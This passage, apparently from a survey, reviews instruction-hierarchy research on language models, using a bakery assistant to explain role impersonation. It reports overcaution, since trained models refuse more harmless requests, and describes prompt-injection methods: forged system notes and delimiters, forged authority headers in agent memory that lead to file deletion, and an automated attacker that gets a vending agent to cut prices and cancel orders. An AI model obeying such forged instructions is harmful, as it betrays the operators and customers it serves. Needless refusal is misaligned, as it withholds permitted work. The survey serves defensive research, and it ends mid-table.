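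The choice of passage matters, since the fixed-text researchers recovered most of the attack's success by searching for better replacement markers. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, they found the best markers by comparing vectors. Outsiders can't see a closed model's vectors, so the forged conversations must have worked on the closed models some other way.

Differences between the models are another likely cause. The closed models are newer and may be better at inferring a message boundary from text that only resembles one. Qwen3-8B seemed to do this through reasoning, since look-alikes became much weaker when the researchers turned its reasoning off. Greater ability might therefore make a model easier to fool. Size alone does not have this effect, though, since the advantage of reserved tokens on direct-harm cases rose from 8.1 percentage points on Qwen3-8B to 18.0 on the larger Qwen3-32B.

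Edelman and colleagues say that the forged markers reached the models as ordinary tokens, but this is less certain for closed models, because the provider's servers convert the text to tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* leaves such services out because they accept only text, so an outside researcher cannot choose the tokens. If a provider's software let a reserved token through, an attack that appeared to use look-alikes would be stronger than look-alikes alone would make it. Neither study offers evidence that this happened, and the results can be explained without it. Qwen3.5-27B, which researchers can run themselves, misidentified the source every time when given look-alikes of its own markers.

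The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how much reserved tokens add to a forged passage and the other how well a passage can work without them. Researchers could test both by giving the longer forged conversation to Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, once with reserved tokens and once with look-alikes. If the look-alikes did nearly as well, the earlier passage was probably too weak. If they still fell far behind, the models themselves would more likely explain the difference, and only the providers of closed models could run the same comparison on them.

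## Failing to recognize the source and failing to obey the ranking

Mistaking a customer's message for the bakery's own makes a model more likely to obey it only if the model also gives the bakery's instructions more weight than the customer's. The argument that impersonation works through mistaken identity therefore assumes both that models give more weight to instructions from higher roles and that they judge roles by cues an attacker can write. If both are true, text with the right cues gains the higher role's weight.

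Suppose a model obeys a certain demand with probability $s_L$ when it correctly treats the demand as a user's, and with probability $s_H$ when the same words arrive in a genuine developer message. If a disguise makes the model mistake the user's text for a developer's with probability $q$, the demand succeeds with probability $q s_H + (1-q) s_L$. The gain from the disguise is

$$
G = q\,(s_H - s_L).
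$$

The bakery's assistant might grant half price 10% of the time when a customer asks plainly and 90% of the time when a developer orders it. A disguise that makes the model mistake the customer's message for the developer's half the time would then raise the customer's success rate from 10% to 50%.

Because the gain is a product, it disappears if either premise fails. Disguised text should also never work better than the same text in the genuine higher role. If it does, something other than confusion about the text's source is contributing to its success.

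Role probes and forged conversations support the premise about cues. Testing the premise about weight requires conflicts in which nobody disguises anything.

### Two imaginary assistants

Suppose the bakery can choose between two assistants, each with one fault. The first labels every passage with its true source but doesn't rank the sources, so when the bakery bans discounts and a customer demands one, it obeys either the bakery or the customer at random. The second always obeys the highest role but mistakes any good imitation of a developer message for a real one.

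| Test | Perfect labels, no preference | Strict ranking, fooled by imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Customer plainly demands half price | Succeeds half the time | Fails |
| Customer puts the demand in a forged developer message | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds |
| Researchers check which source the model assigns to the forgery | Customer | Developer |
| Bakery swaps the genuine roles of the demand and the ban | No change | The demand now wins |

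An attacker gains nothing by disguising a message to the assistant with perfect labels, but a customer can get cheap croissants from it by asking twice. The strict assistant resists plain demands, open defiance and ordinary instructions on web pages, and fails only against forged messages. The assistant with perfect labels would therefore look safer on a benchmark made up entirely of forged messages, although it doesn't enforce the bakery's rules at all and better training at spotting forgeries wouldn't change that.

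A high attack success rate can result from either fault. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how often the same demand succeeds without the disguise, and they need some measure of which source the model attributed the disguised demand to.

### Conflicts without a disguise

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of mutually exclusive formatting rules, such as writing only in English or only in French. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message, and also tested each pair with the rules swapped. With 100 tasks and six pairs, this made 1,200 prompts, each in a short and a detailed version. When the models received a single rule, they followed it 75–91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the models' average rates of following the system message's rule ranged from 10% to 46%.

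Some of the models' choices had little to do with roles. When the user message contained both rules and gave neither priority, all six models favored lowercase over capitals. A system message that requires capitals has to overcome that preference as well as the user's request.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of conflict, with 3,538 examples in nine tasks, including some in which a tool result contradicts the user. It compares each model's score when all the instructions are compatible and in one message with its score when a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 91.9 to 70.0, and that of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B from 92.3 to 14.0. In most errors, the model carried out the lower-ranked instruction.

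Tone also mattered. On a verb-extraction task, stricter wording in the lower-ranked instruction cut the average score from 31.8 to 9.3. Strict wording does not suggest a different author, so an imitation policy may work partly because it sounds firm.

Newer models do better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, including 365 controls that contained no conflict. The researchers work at HiddenLayer, which published Policy Puppetry. On average, models followed the system's instructions in 84.6% of conflicts between the system and the user, and the user's instructions in 69.6% of conflicts between the user and a tool result. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so some models now follow the ranking almost every time, while others usually do not.

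These averages are weaker evidence about roles than they appear. In the conflicts with users, the system message sets a restriction and the user asks the model to break it, so a model that obeyed restrictions from anyone would also score well. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each pair of rules and then swapping the roles.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings with up to 12 levels on 853 tasks. Even leading models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.4, completed only about 40% correctly. However, each instruction's rank comes from a number in a plain-text tag, not from a role, and the conflicting instructions are all in the same message. The test therefore shows how well models apply a ranking that is written out for them, not how much weight they give to a system message.

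The scoring is also strict. A coding task has six winning style rules on average, and the model passes only if it follows all of them and the program works. A model that followed each rule 86% of the time would follow all six only about 40% of the time ($0.86^6 \approx 0.40$). Laddha and colleagues used a simpler test that scored one choice at a time. Qwen3.5-27B followed numbered priorities in 98.5% of the replies that followed any of the instructions, and in 87.1% of all replies.

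Written tags are vulnerable to impersonation because anyone who can type one can claim the top rank. The many-tier benchmark does not test this weakness, since trusted software is assumed to assign its tags. Changing only the format of the tags lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than eight percentage points, which would not happen if the models applied the ranking reliably.

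### The weight of the role itself

A model that follows the system message in only 10% of conflicts may still give the system role some weight. Perhaps it would have followed the same instruction even less often in a user message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured this directly with 41 kinds of conflict. They placed each pair of instructions once in separate system and user messages, and once together in a single user message. Their measure of the system role's authority is

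$$
\text{SAD} = P(\text{system instruction wins}) - P(\text{first instruction wins in one user message}).
$$

The difference was +45 percentage points for Google's Gemma-4-31B, +20 for gpt-oss-20b and +19 for a smaller Gemma 4 model. It was close to zero for two other Gemma models. One of those, Gemma 3, has a chat template that puts system text inside the user message, which would explain why the role had no effect. The difference was negative for Qwen2.5-7B (−15) and two Llama models (−26 and −29). All eight models followed single instructions at least 94% of the time, so inability to carry out the instructions does not explain the results.

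Balp-Straffon and colleagues moved an instruction into the system role and split the message at the same time, so the split may account for some of the apparent penalty in their negative figures. Laddha and colleagues tested other models and found that splitting two instructions into separate messages cut the first one's share of wins by 20 to 61 points, even though both messages had the user role. The negative figures therefore don't necessarily show that these models penalize system messages, and the positive figures may understate how much weight the role has.

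Laddha and colleagues' comparison of a real operator message with labeled user text is cleaner because it keeps the two competing instructions in separate messages. When the operator's policy came second, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in a real developer message and 54–63% of the time in a labeled user message. The wording was identical, so the role itself gave the policy more weight. The real role did not help the Qwen models overall. When the policy came first, they followed it less often in the system message than in labeled user text.

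In tool and file tasks, the real policy was less effective than labeled user text, even for gpt-oss. The labeled text therefore exceeds the ceiling set by the formula above, since text that worked only by passing for an operator's policy could not be more effective than the real one. The cause may be that the templates also put descriptions of the available tools into the system or developer message, so the real policy sits next to those descriptions while the labeled version comes after them. In formatting tasks, which offered no such tools, none of the models showed this drop.

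The premise about weight therefore holds for only some models. The mistaken-identity argument is strongest for gpt-oss-20b, because researchers have evidence for both premises on that model. It gives extra weight to developer messages and, to a lesser degree, to user messages. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, it followed a user's instruction over a conflicting one in a tool result 77% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that injected commands succeeded more often when the model's activations resembled those for user text.

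The argument is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, which shows no sign of ranking system messages above user messages. In the experiment that held the text fixed, a forged system message inside a tool result hijacked the model 98% of the time, but reserved tokens helped a forged user message about as much. The attacker probably gained because the forged text seemed to be outside the tool result, or seemed to be the latest message, rather than because of a system message's rank.

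### Authority without a mistaken role

When a customer writes that the manager has approved half price, the assistant might correctly recognize that the message comes from the customer rather than the developer, but still believe the claim about the manager and obey.

*Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, final version March 2026) reported that such social cues influence models more than the system and user roles do. The researchers put both rules in a user message and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The rule with the more authoritative source won 42–60% of the time, depending on the cue and prompt length, while a rule in the system message won only 7–11% of the time.

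That comparison exaggerates the effect of the cues. If a model ignored the sources, each rule would still win up to half the time, so a model could reach 42% without deferring to any source. Even 60% could partly reflect the order of the rules, given how much models favor the first instruction in a message.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found a similar contrast inside Llama-3.1-8B by estimating how strongly each instruction pushed the model toward the first token of its reply. A system instruction contributed at least as much as the conflicting user instruction in 6.5% of prompts. When both instructions were in the user message and one was presented as having majority support, that one contributed at least as much as the other in 71.0% of prompts. Probes trained to predict which instruction would prevail used almost unrelated directions for the two kinds of conflict. The model may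 therefore process claims of social authority separately from roles. If so, teaching it to identify roles would not stop the manager trick.

Claims of authority can also seem to cause compliance that a plausible request would have produced anyway. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested AI agents by planting notes in their stored memory that told them to delete files. With a forged official header, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro issued the deletion command in every trial. Without the header, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62%, so the header mattered. But in a related test, all ten models also carried out a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority. The agents' system prompt did not forbid deletion, which made any request easier to accept.

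### Recognizing the source and disobeying

The assistant with perfect labels and no preference is imaginary, but real models might have a milder form of its fault, in which they represent the source of each instruction correctly and still follow the wrong one. Several experiments seem to show this, though most measure something slightly different.

In Geng and colleagues' tests, models occasionally flagged conflicts between their instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B flagged a conflict, it still followed the user's rule 50% of the time and the system's 20% of the time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, followed the user's rule in under 1% of such cases, though about half of its replies satisfied neither rule. Llama had evidently detected the conflict, but that does not show it had connected each rule with the right role.

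*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives a clearer example. A system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and after some unrelated conversation the user asked for French. The model stayed in English 61.7% of the time with one extra exchange in between, but never with eight. Yet when the researchers asked it to check whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it detected the conflict almost every time. The information was still available to the model, but it failed to use it when writing an ordinary reply. The question may have helped by telling the model what to look for.

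Kariyappa and Suh also read models' written reasoning to find where each failure began. A model could overlook or misstate an instruction, resolve the conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision but not follow it in the reply. On safety tasks, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors were of the last kind. In one example, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then rewrote its instructions as pseudocode with the code included.

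The middle category, resolving the conflict wrongly, does not separate the two faults that matter most for impersonation. It includes both a model that attributes an instruction to the wrong role and one that identifies the role correctly but applies the wrong ranking. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of what the model computed.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies the same categories to cases where the system and the user request different tasks. On Qwen3.6-27B, 97.5% of the failures it analyzed came after a correct decision. On Gemma-4-12B, 53.9% came from missing or misreading an instruction. But the analysis covers only replies that completed neither task, so it leaves out the cases where a model did what the user wanted, which most resemble a successful attack.

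Evidence from inside models doesn't settle the question either. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes could usually predict which side Llama-3.1-8B would take, but they read the activations just before the reply began, so they may have detected a decision the model had already made. A probe could detect such a decision equally well in a model that had confused the two roles.

Leong's probes did target the source, and identified it with 97.5–100% accuracy in four open models. But they were almost as accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, and their accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and other delimiters. The probes seem to have detected formatting rather than the model's understanding of who wrote the text.

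The first version of Leong's paper reported that GPT-4.1 mini detected forged authority in 98.7% of replies and still obeyed in 99.3%. Leong withdrew that interpretation in October 2026 because the automated keyword search had mostly matched phrases that denied a problem. Two judges reread the replies and found that at most one in 150 called the claim fabricated. In a new test of ten models, only 25 of 509 deletions came with any expression of doubt.

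Zeng, Lee and colleagues took a different approach and changed the weight of each instruction inside the model. Their method, V-Steer, works on attention heads, the parts of a network that combine information from earlier tokens. A head gives each token $t$ an attention weight $\alpha_t$ and adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_t$. V-Steer multiplies each vector by a factor $m_t$, so the head's output becomes

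$$
o = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_t\, v_t.
$$

The factor is above 1 for tokens in the higher-ranked instruction, below 1 for tokens in the conflicting one, and 1 for all other tokens. V-Steer applies the factor only in heads where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the first token of the reply.

On the short *Control Illusion* prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's rule from 6.8% to 83.5%, without any training. In one version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B went from 4.9% to 92.0%. The models had processed the system's instruction well enough to carry it out, which is good evidence that these models fail in plain conflicts because they give the user's instruction more weight.

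V-Steer receives the ranking from outside, so its results are not evidence that the models knew which instruction ranked higher. When the researchers reversed it to weaken the chief executive's rule and strengthen the intern's, the executive's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. Because V-Steer strengthens whichever text the software selects, it would also strengthen a customer's forged policy if the software chose the privileged text by its appearance. The bakery would therefore have to choose that text using the role labels its software already records.

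## Training models to rank instructions by source

V-Steer changes how a finished model weighs its instructions while it writes a reply. Developers more often try to teach the ranking by fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on conversations with conflicting instructions. A model could do well on these by learning to check which role each passage came under, in which case no disguise should fool it. It could also do well by learning what attacks tend to look like, but that protects it only until someone invents a new disguise. Both kinds of learning raise scores on the same benchmarks.

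### The first training method

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues published the first method for training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. They divided lower-ranked instructions into those that fit the higher-ranked ones and those that do not, and generated examples of each.

Context synthesis creates training examples for compatible instructions. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and splits it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". The researchers put these pieces in messages of different rank and train a model to give the reply it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message. This teaches the model to obey a user who adds a reasonable detail.

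For incompatible instructions, the researchers used context ignorance, which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text. The user's text announces an important update and tells the model to become a greeting bot and output only a greeting. The correct reply lists the verbs in that announcement, "are, output". To collect such replies, the researchers gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the injection still worked and trained on the rest without the extra message. If the model could not sensibly proceed, the target reply was a refusal.

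They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. The largest gain in robustness was 63%, against attempts to extract the system message. Robustness also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had left out of training, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract a password. In one password attack, a user message posed as a system note exempting the chat from the usual rules. The comparison model revealed the password, while the model trained on the hierarchy examples refused.

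The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two of the four tests for over-refusal. One test consisted of innocent questions about the system message, and the other of permitted requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Wallace and colleagues expected little effect on ordinary use because they had deliberately chosen borderline requests for both tests. Still, the refusals on the second test suggest that the model was reacting partly to a request's style.

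### How IH-Challenge works

In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a training set for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's trial replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three problems that the dataset was designed to avoid. A model may rank its instructions correctly but still fail because they are difficult to follow. A language model that scores the replies may score them wrongly. The model in training may also learn to refuse everything because doing so earns a high score.

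Guo and colleagues give an example of bad scoring. A system message told a model to label the mood of each message in lowercase. A lower-ranked message asked for a capital letter instead. The model correctly answered "positive" in lowercase, but the judge scored this as a win for the attacker.

Their method therefore starts with tasks that a short program can check. A language model writes a high-ranked instruction, such as a rule that every reply must include the word "kiwi", and leaves a blank for a lower-ranked message. It also writes a Python program that tests whether a reply obeys the instruction, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers keep the task only if the program sorts the samples correctly, and then review it by hand.

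A second language model, which has no safety guardrails, acts as the attacker and fills the blank. It is given the high-ranked instruction and drafts a message meant to make the current version of the trained model break that instruction. It then receives the program's verdict, sometimes with the trained model's reply, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The trained model answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and training favors those that passed. The attacker is not trained, but its attacks become harder because it keeps testing them against a model that is improving.

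Some tasks combine up to six rules, and others require the model to classify a message and reply in a strict format. The last family of tasks penalizes needless refusal. For example, a system message gives the model a secret PIN to protect, and a user asks for a made-up PIN to use in a test. The attacker rewrites this harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. On safety-sensitive conversations, helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

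### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues used IH-Challenge to train GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness, developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
| Robustness, system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| Robustness, OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
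| Unsafe replies with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show small losses in chat quality. The paper calls them slight regressions, but OpenAI's announcement lists them under the heading "No capability regressions". Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed.

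In one test, the attacker's message contained a fake system message that gave the attacker authority. The trained model resisted this impersonation significantly better than the original model did. Guo and colleagues describe the attacks in this test as held out, meaning they were not used in training. But the attacker used in training could also write fake system messages and was instructed to explore many strategies, so the model may have been trained on similar attacks.

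OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which paid attackers could revise their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, although they made more attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R (about 52 instead of 33). Adding an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checks each reply against the ranking, reduced their success rate to 7.1%. Since the attackers could invent new messages, the model must have learned more than a list of known phrases.

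Finally, the researchers reversed the reward and trained an attacker against GPT-5-Mini-R, which they kept fixed. The attacker started as a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. Its success rate began low and rose throughout training, but much more slowly when the output monitor was in place. GPT-5-Mini-R evidently still had weaknesses that the attacker it was trained against had not exposed.

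### Training the attacker and defender together

Guo and colleagues asked what would happen if attackers and defenders learned at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, describes a system trained this way. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while a group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate training examples for GPT-5.6.

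GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also got an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red found attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, the form of impersonation that Ye and colleagues studied. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this in environments that were not used in training, but the same system wrote both the training and test attacks, so a new attacker might find other weaknesses.

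Results on an earlier model give some reason to expect that. OpenAI has used predecessors of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.3. Yet in tests by Edelman and colleagues, forged user requests worked on GPT-5.4 almost as often as real ones, so training against a strong automated attacker had not taught that model to identify the user reliably. Their comparison did not include GPT-5.6 Sol.

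### Five levels of authority

Most of this training covers three or four levels of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on five: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data from tools. Any two levels can conflict, so the model has to learn ten comparisons.

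They used direct preference optimization, which gives a model a good and a bad reply to the same prompt and trains it to favor the good one. The standard method treats all mistakes as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger added a margin that depends on the levels involved. If level $i$ should win and level $j$ tries to override it, counting from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom, the loss for one example is

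$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta r - \delta(i,j)\big), \qquad \delta(i,j) = \alpha\,(j-i)(4-i).
$$

Here $\Delta r$ measures how far training has moved the model toward the good reply and away from the bad one. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A larger margin $\delta$ means the model must favor the good reply more strongly before the loss becomes small. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the margin is $0.3 \times 4 \times 4 = 4.8$ for an attempt to override the platform's rules through a tool result, and $0.3 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.3$ for an attempt to override only the user.

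The trained model resolved 83.8% of conflicts correctly, averaged over the ten comparisons, and refused 5.7% of matched harmless requests. Without the margin, it resolved 81.4% of conflicts correctly and refused 12.0% of the harmless requests. The margin therefore helped mainly by reducing needless refusals.

The original model resolved only 24.5% of the conflicts, but this low score exaggerates the improvement from training. The researchers had added markers for the five levels that the original model had never seen, and it gave an empty reply to about half of the conflict prompts. When they presented the same conflicts as plain text without markers, the original model scored 66.0% and the trained one 79.3%.

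Nothing in the plain-text prompts stated which level a passage belonged to, so the model must have relied on the order of the passages or on what they said. Another experiment suggests that wording mattered. Bolliger and Jäger trained a version that treated the top three levels as one. It still correctly resolved most conflicts in which the platform's rules should win, apparently because such rules are easy to recognize from their wording. The developer's prompt and a user's settings have no such distinctive wording, and the model correctly resolved only 51.1% of the conflicts between them.

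A model that recognizes platform rules by their wording could be vulnerable to a customer who imitates that wording. Bolliger and Jäger did not test attacks designed against their model, and their results come from one model with a single training run per version.

### Reasoning about who said what

Models that write out their reasoning can also learn to compare the sources of their instructions before answering. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) introduces VerIH, a set of 7,192 training examples. In half of them, the system message conflicts with the user's request. In one, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, but the user asks for a plan for a cheap, healthy meal without special formatting. A program checks whether the reply obeys the system message.

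During training, the system message also included a hint to think about how the system and user instructions relate and to favor the system instructions if they conflict. The table shows scores on the conflict examples in IHEval, where the trained models also received the hint.

| Model | Reasoning, no hint | Reasoning with hint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
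| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training raised the scores of the four smaller models 17 to 23 points above what the hint alone achieved. On the largest and newest model, the hint produced nearly all of the improvement. That model could apparently already apply the ranking but often didn't without a reminder.

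On Qwen3-8B, training without conflicts raised the score from 46.5% to 54.0%, so almost half the gain came from better general instruction-following. Training on conflicts with reasoning switched off produced no gain (45.3%).

The training examples contained nothing about safety, but the training also reduced jailbreaks when Zheng and colleagues put safety rules in the system prompt. On one test set, harmful replies from Qwen3-8B fell from 64% to 41%. On another, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 49% to 33%. But on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the injection success rate rose from 40% to 58%, although the model became much better at handling legitimate requests in the same test set.

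Reasoning about the ranking does not help a model that has already mistaken a customer's message for the developer's. It can make the mistake more likely, as it apparently did when Qwen3-8B was given look-alike markers. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model but did not test such markers separately, so it is unclear whether their training would reduce or increase that vulnerability.

### Learning the source or learning the pattern

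In the training sets of Wallace, Guo, Bolliger, Zheng and their colleagues, text that tries to override a rule always appears in the lower-ranked role. A model can therefore earn a perfect score by ignoring any text that reads like an override, without checking which role it appears in.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use roles to weigh instructions. They wrote system messages for assistants in fields such as finance and law, each with a fixed refusal for certain requests. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore those constraints, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. A model that uses roles should give the added sentence more weight when it is in the system message.

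| Model | Refusals, override in user message | Refusals, override in system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 trained on data like that of Wallace and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model distinguished somewhat between the roles, but training almost removed the difference. This is good evidence that the model had learned to resist a type of sentence, whichever role it appeared in. It is not conclusive, because a system message that sets a rule and immediately cancels it is strange, and a cautious model might reasonably keep the rule. Wang and colleagues also tested a model trained on their recreation of the data, not OpenAI's own model.

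However, a detail of the original experiment supports their interpretation. When Wallace and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, they put the jailbreak text in the system message, the highest role in their ranking. Robustness still rose by more than 30%, so the model must have resisted that text for some reason other than a low-ranked source.

Removing attacks from the training data does not solve the problem by itself. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 ordinary examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system message was an instruction to classify questions as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical". This training raised resistance to one set of prompt-extraction attacks from 4% to only 33%.

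But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies hardly changed, because it had learned which kinds of task to treat as instructions. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to the same attacks to 96%, but the model then learned another shortcut, which was to favor whatever was closest to the start of the text. If a few general sentences came before the main instruction in the system message, the model often followed the user instead. On one test, its success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

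*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* describes a more systematic use of exchanged instructions. Each training example has two text-editing instructions that apply to each other. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user tells it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The correct reply is the user's message inside XML tags. Each instruction can appear in either role, so neither the type of task nor suspicious wording indicates which one the model should follow.

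The researchers trained two models on 9,544 such examples and tested them on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts. They divided each model's performance under conflict by its performance without one. Training raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 on Gemma-4-12B. Adding the examples to part of an existing NVIDIA training set gave ratios 18.0 and 10.5 points higher than training on that part alone. When the models trained only on the new examples, their average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points.

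These gains cannot come from memorizing attack phrases, since the training examples contain none. They are the best evidence so far that a model can learn something general about how instructions rank. But the system message always came first, so a model could also have learned to apply the first instruction to the second message. This resembles the shortcut Wang and colleagues found, and it would work on most ordinary conversations too. The researchers did not test attacks designed against the trained models.

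### A test that could decide

An experiment could settle this by varying a message's role and its disguise separately. For example, the bakery's assistant might normally reply in English, and a later message might tell it to switch to French. A harmless instruction like this works best because safety training gives the model no reason to refuse it.

| How the instruction arrives | Model that learned the source | Model that learned attack patterns |
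|---|---|---|
| User message, familiar disguise | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| User message, new disguise | Ignores it | Obeys it |
| Developer message, same wording as the familiar disguise | Obeys it | Ignores it |

Most benchmarks cover only the first row, where the two models behave identically. Human attackers and trained attackers cover the second row, and Wang and colleagues tested something like the third. Testing all three on the same model before and after training would be much more informative.

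The third row matters because a model can resist disguised instructions by ignoring the developer's real ones too. In the earlier formula, the gain from a disguise is $G = q(s_H - s_L)$, where $q$ is the chance that the model mistakes the text for the developer's. The trained GPT-3.5 model obeyed the override 0.8% of the time when it was in the system message and 0.2% when it was in the user message, so $s_H - s_L$ was 0.6 percentage points. A disguise could gain no more than that, even if the model mistook the source every time. Training has taught the model to recognize the source only if $q$ falls while the model still obeys the real developer.

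The test should also vary the order of the messages, to rule out a model that gives priority to whichever comes first. Laddha and colleagues did this when they compared real operator messages with labeled user text. Qwen 3.5's chat template rejects a system message that does not come first, so the full test needs a model that accepts a later one, such as gpt-oss. The test should avoid tasks with tools, which made their comparison harder to interpret.

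The new disguises should come from an attacker who has searched for weaknesses in the trained model, since a fixed list might contain only ones that the model easily resists. If the new disguises work no better than a plain user request, but the same words still work in a developer message, the model has learned to use the source. If they work much better than a plain request, the model still relies on cues that the attacker can write.

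## Marking each token with its source inside the model

The source of every token is available to the bakery's software when it assembles a conversation, but the chat template gives the model only a role name and a few markers for each message. Several research groups have changed the input format, or the model itself, so that the model also receives the source as a signal that users cannot type. The designs range from a few protected tokens at each boundary to a label on every token in every layer.

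### Reserved delimiters

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes that applications send a model its instruction and its data separately. A program called the front end joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens. Before doing so, it repeatedly deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of those tokens, until none remains. It also deletes double hash marks, because imitation delimiters that used them had sometimes worked. This would damage an ordinary document with Markdown headings. Tokenizing untrusted text separately avoids that damage.

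The researchers then fine-tuned base models to follow only the instruction part. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they did the same but put a fake reply and fake delimiters before it. They trained the models to ignore these additions. Because the added instructions came from the same collection as the real ones, the models could not learn to reject them by their subject.

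The StruQ researchers tested Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on 208 tasks, with an injected instruction to print a particular word. Copying the undefended models' exact delimiters worked 96% of the time on both of them but never against StruQ. Imitations with changed capitals, missing colons, typos or words with similar vectors worked 61–93% of the time on the undefended models and at most 1% of the time against StruQ. StruQ hardly changed the quality of the models' answers.

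StruQ trains a model toward the right reply but does nothing directly to discourage the wrong one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the separation and the filter but used direct preference optimization, the method that Bolliger and Jäger later adapted for five levels of authority. The loss for one example is theirs without the margin:

$$
L = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta r), \qquad \Delta r = \log\frac{p_1(g)}{p_0(g)} - \log\frac{p_1(b)}{p_0(b)}.
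$$

Here $g$ is a reply to the real instruction and $b$ is a reply to the injected one. For a prompt containing both instructions, $p_0$ is the probability of a reply under the original model, and $p_1$ is its probability under the model being trained. If the bakery asks for a summary of the fair's page, the loss falls as the summary becomes more likely relative to an advertisement for the raffle.

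Hand-written attacks never worked on any of the five models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The next table shows the success rate of the strongest attack that used automated search.

| Model | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
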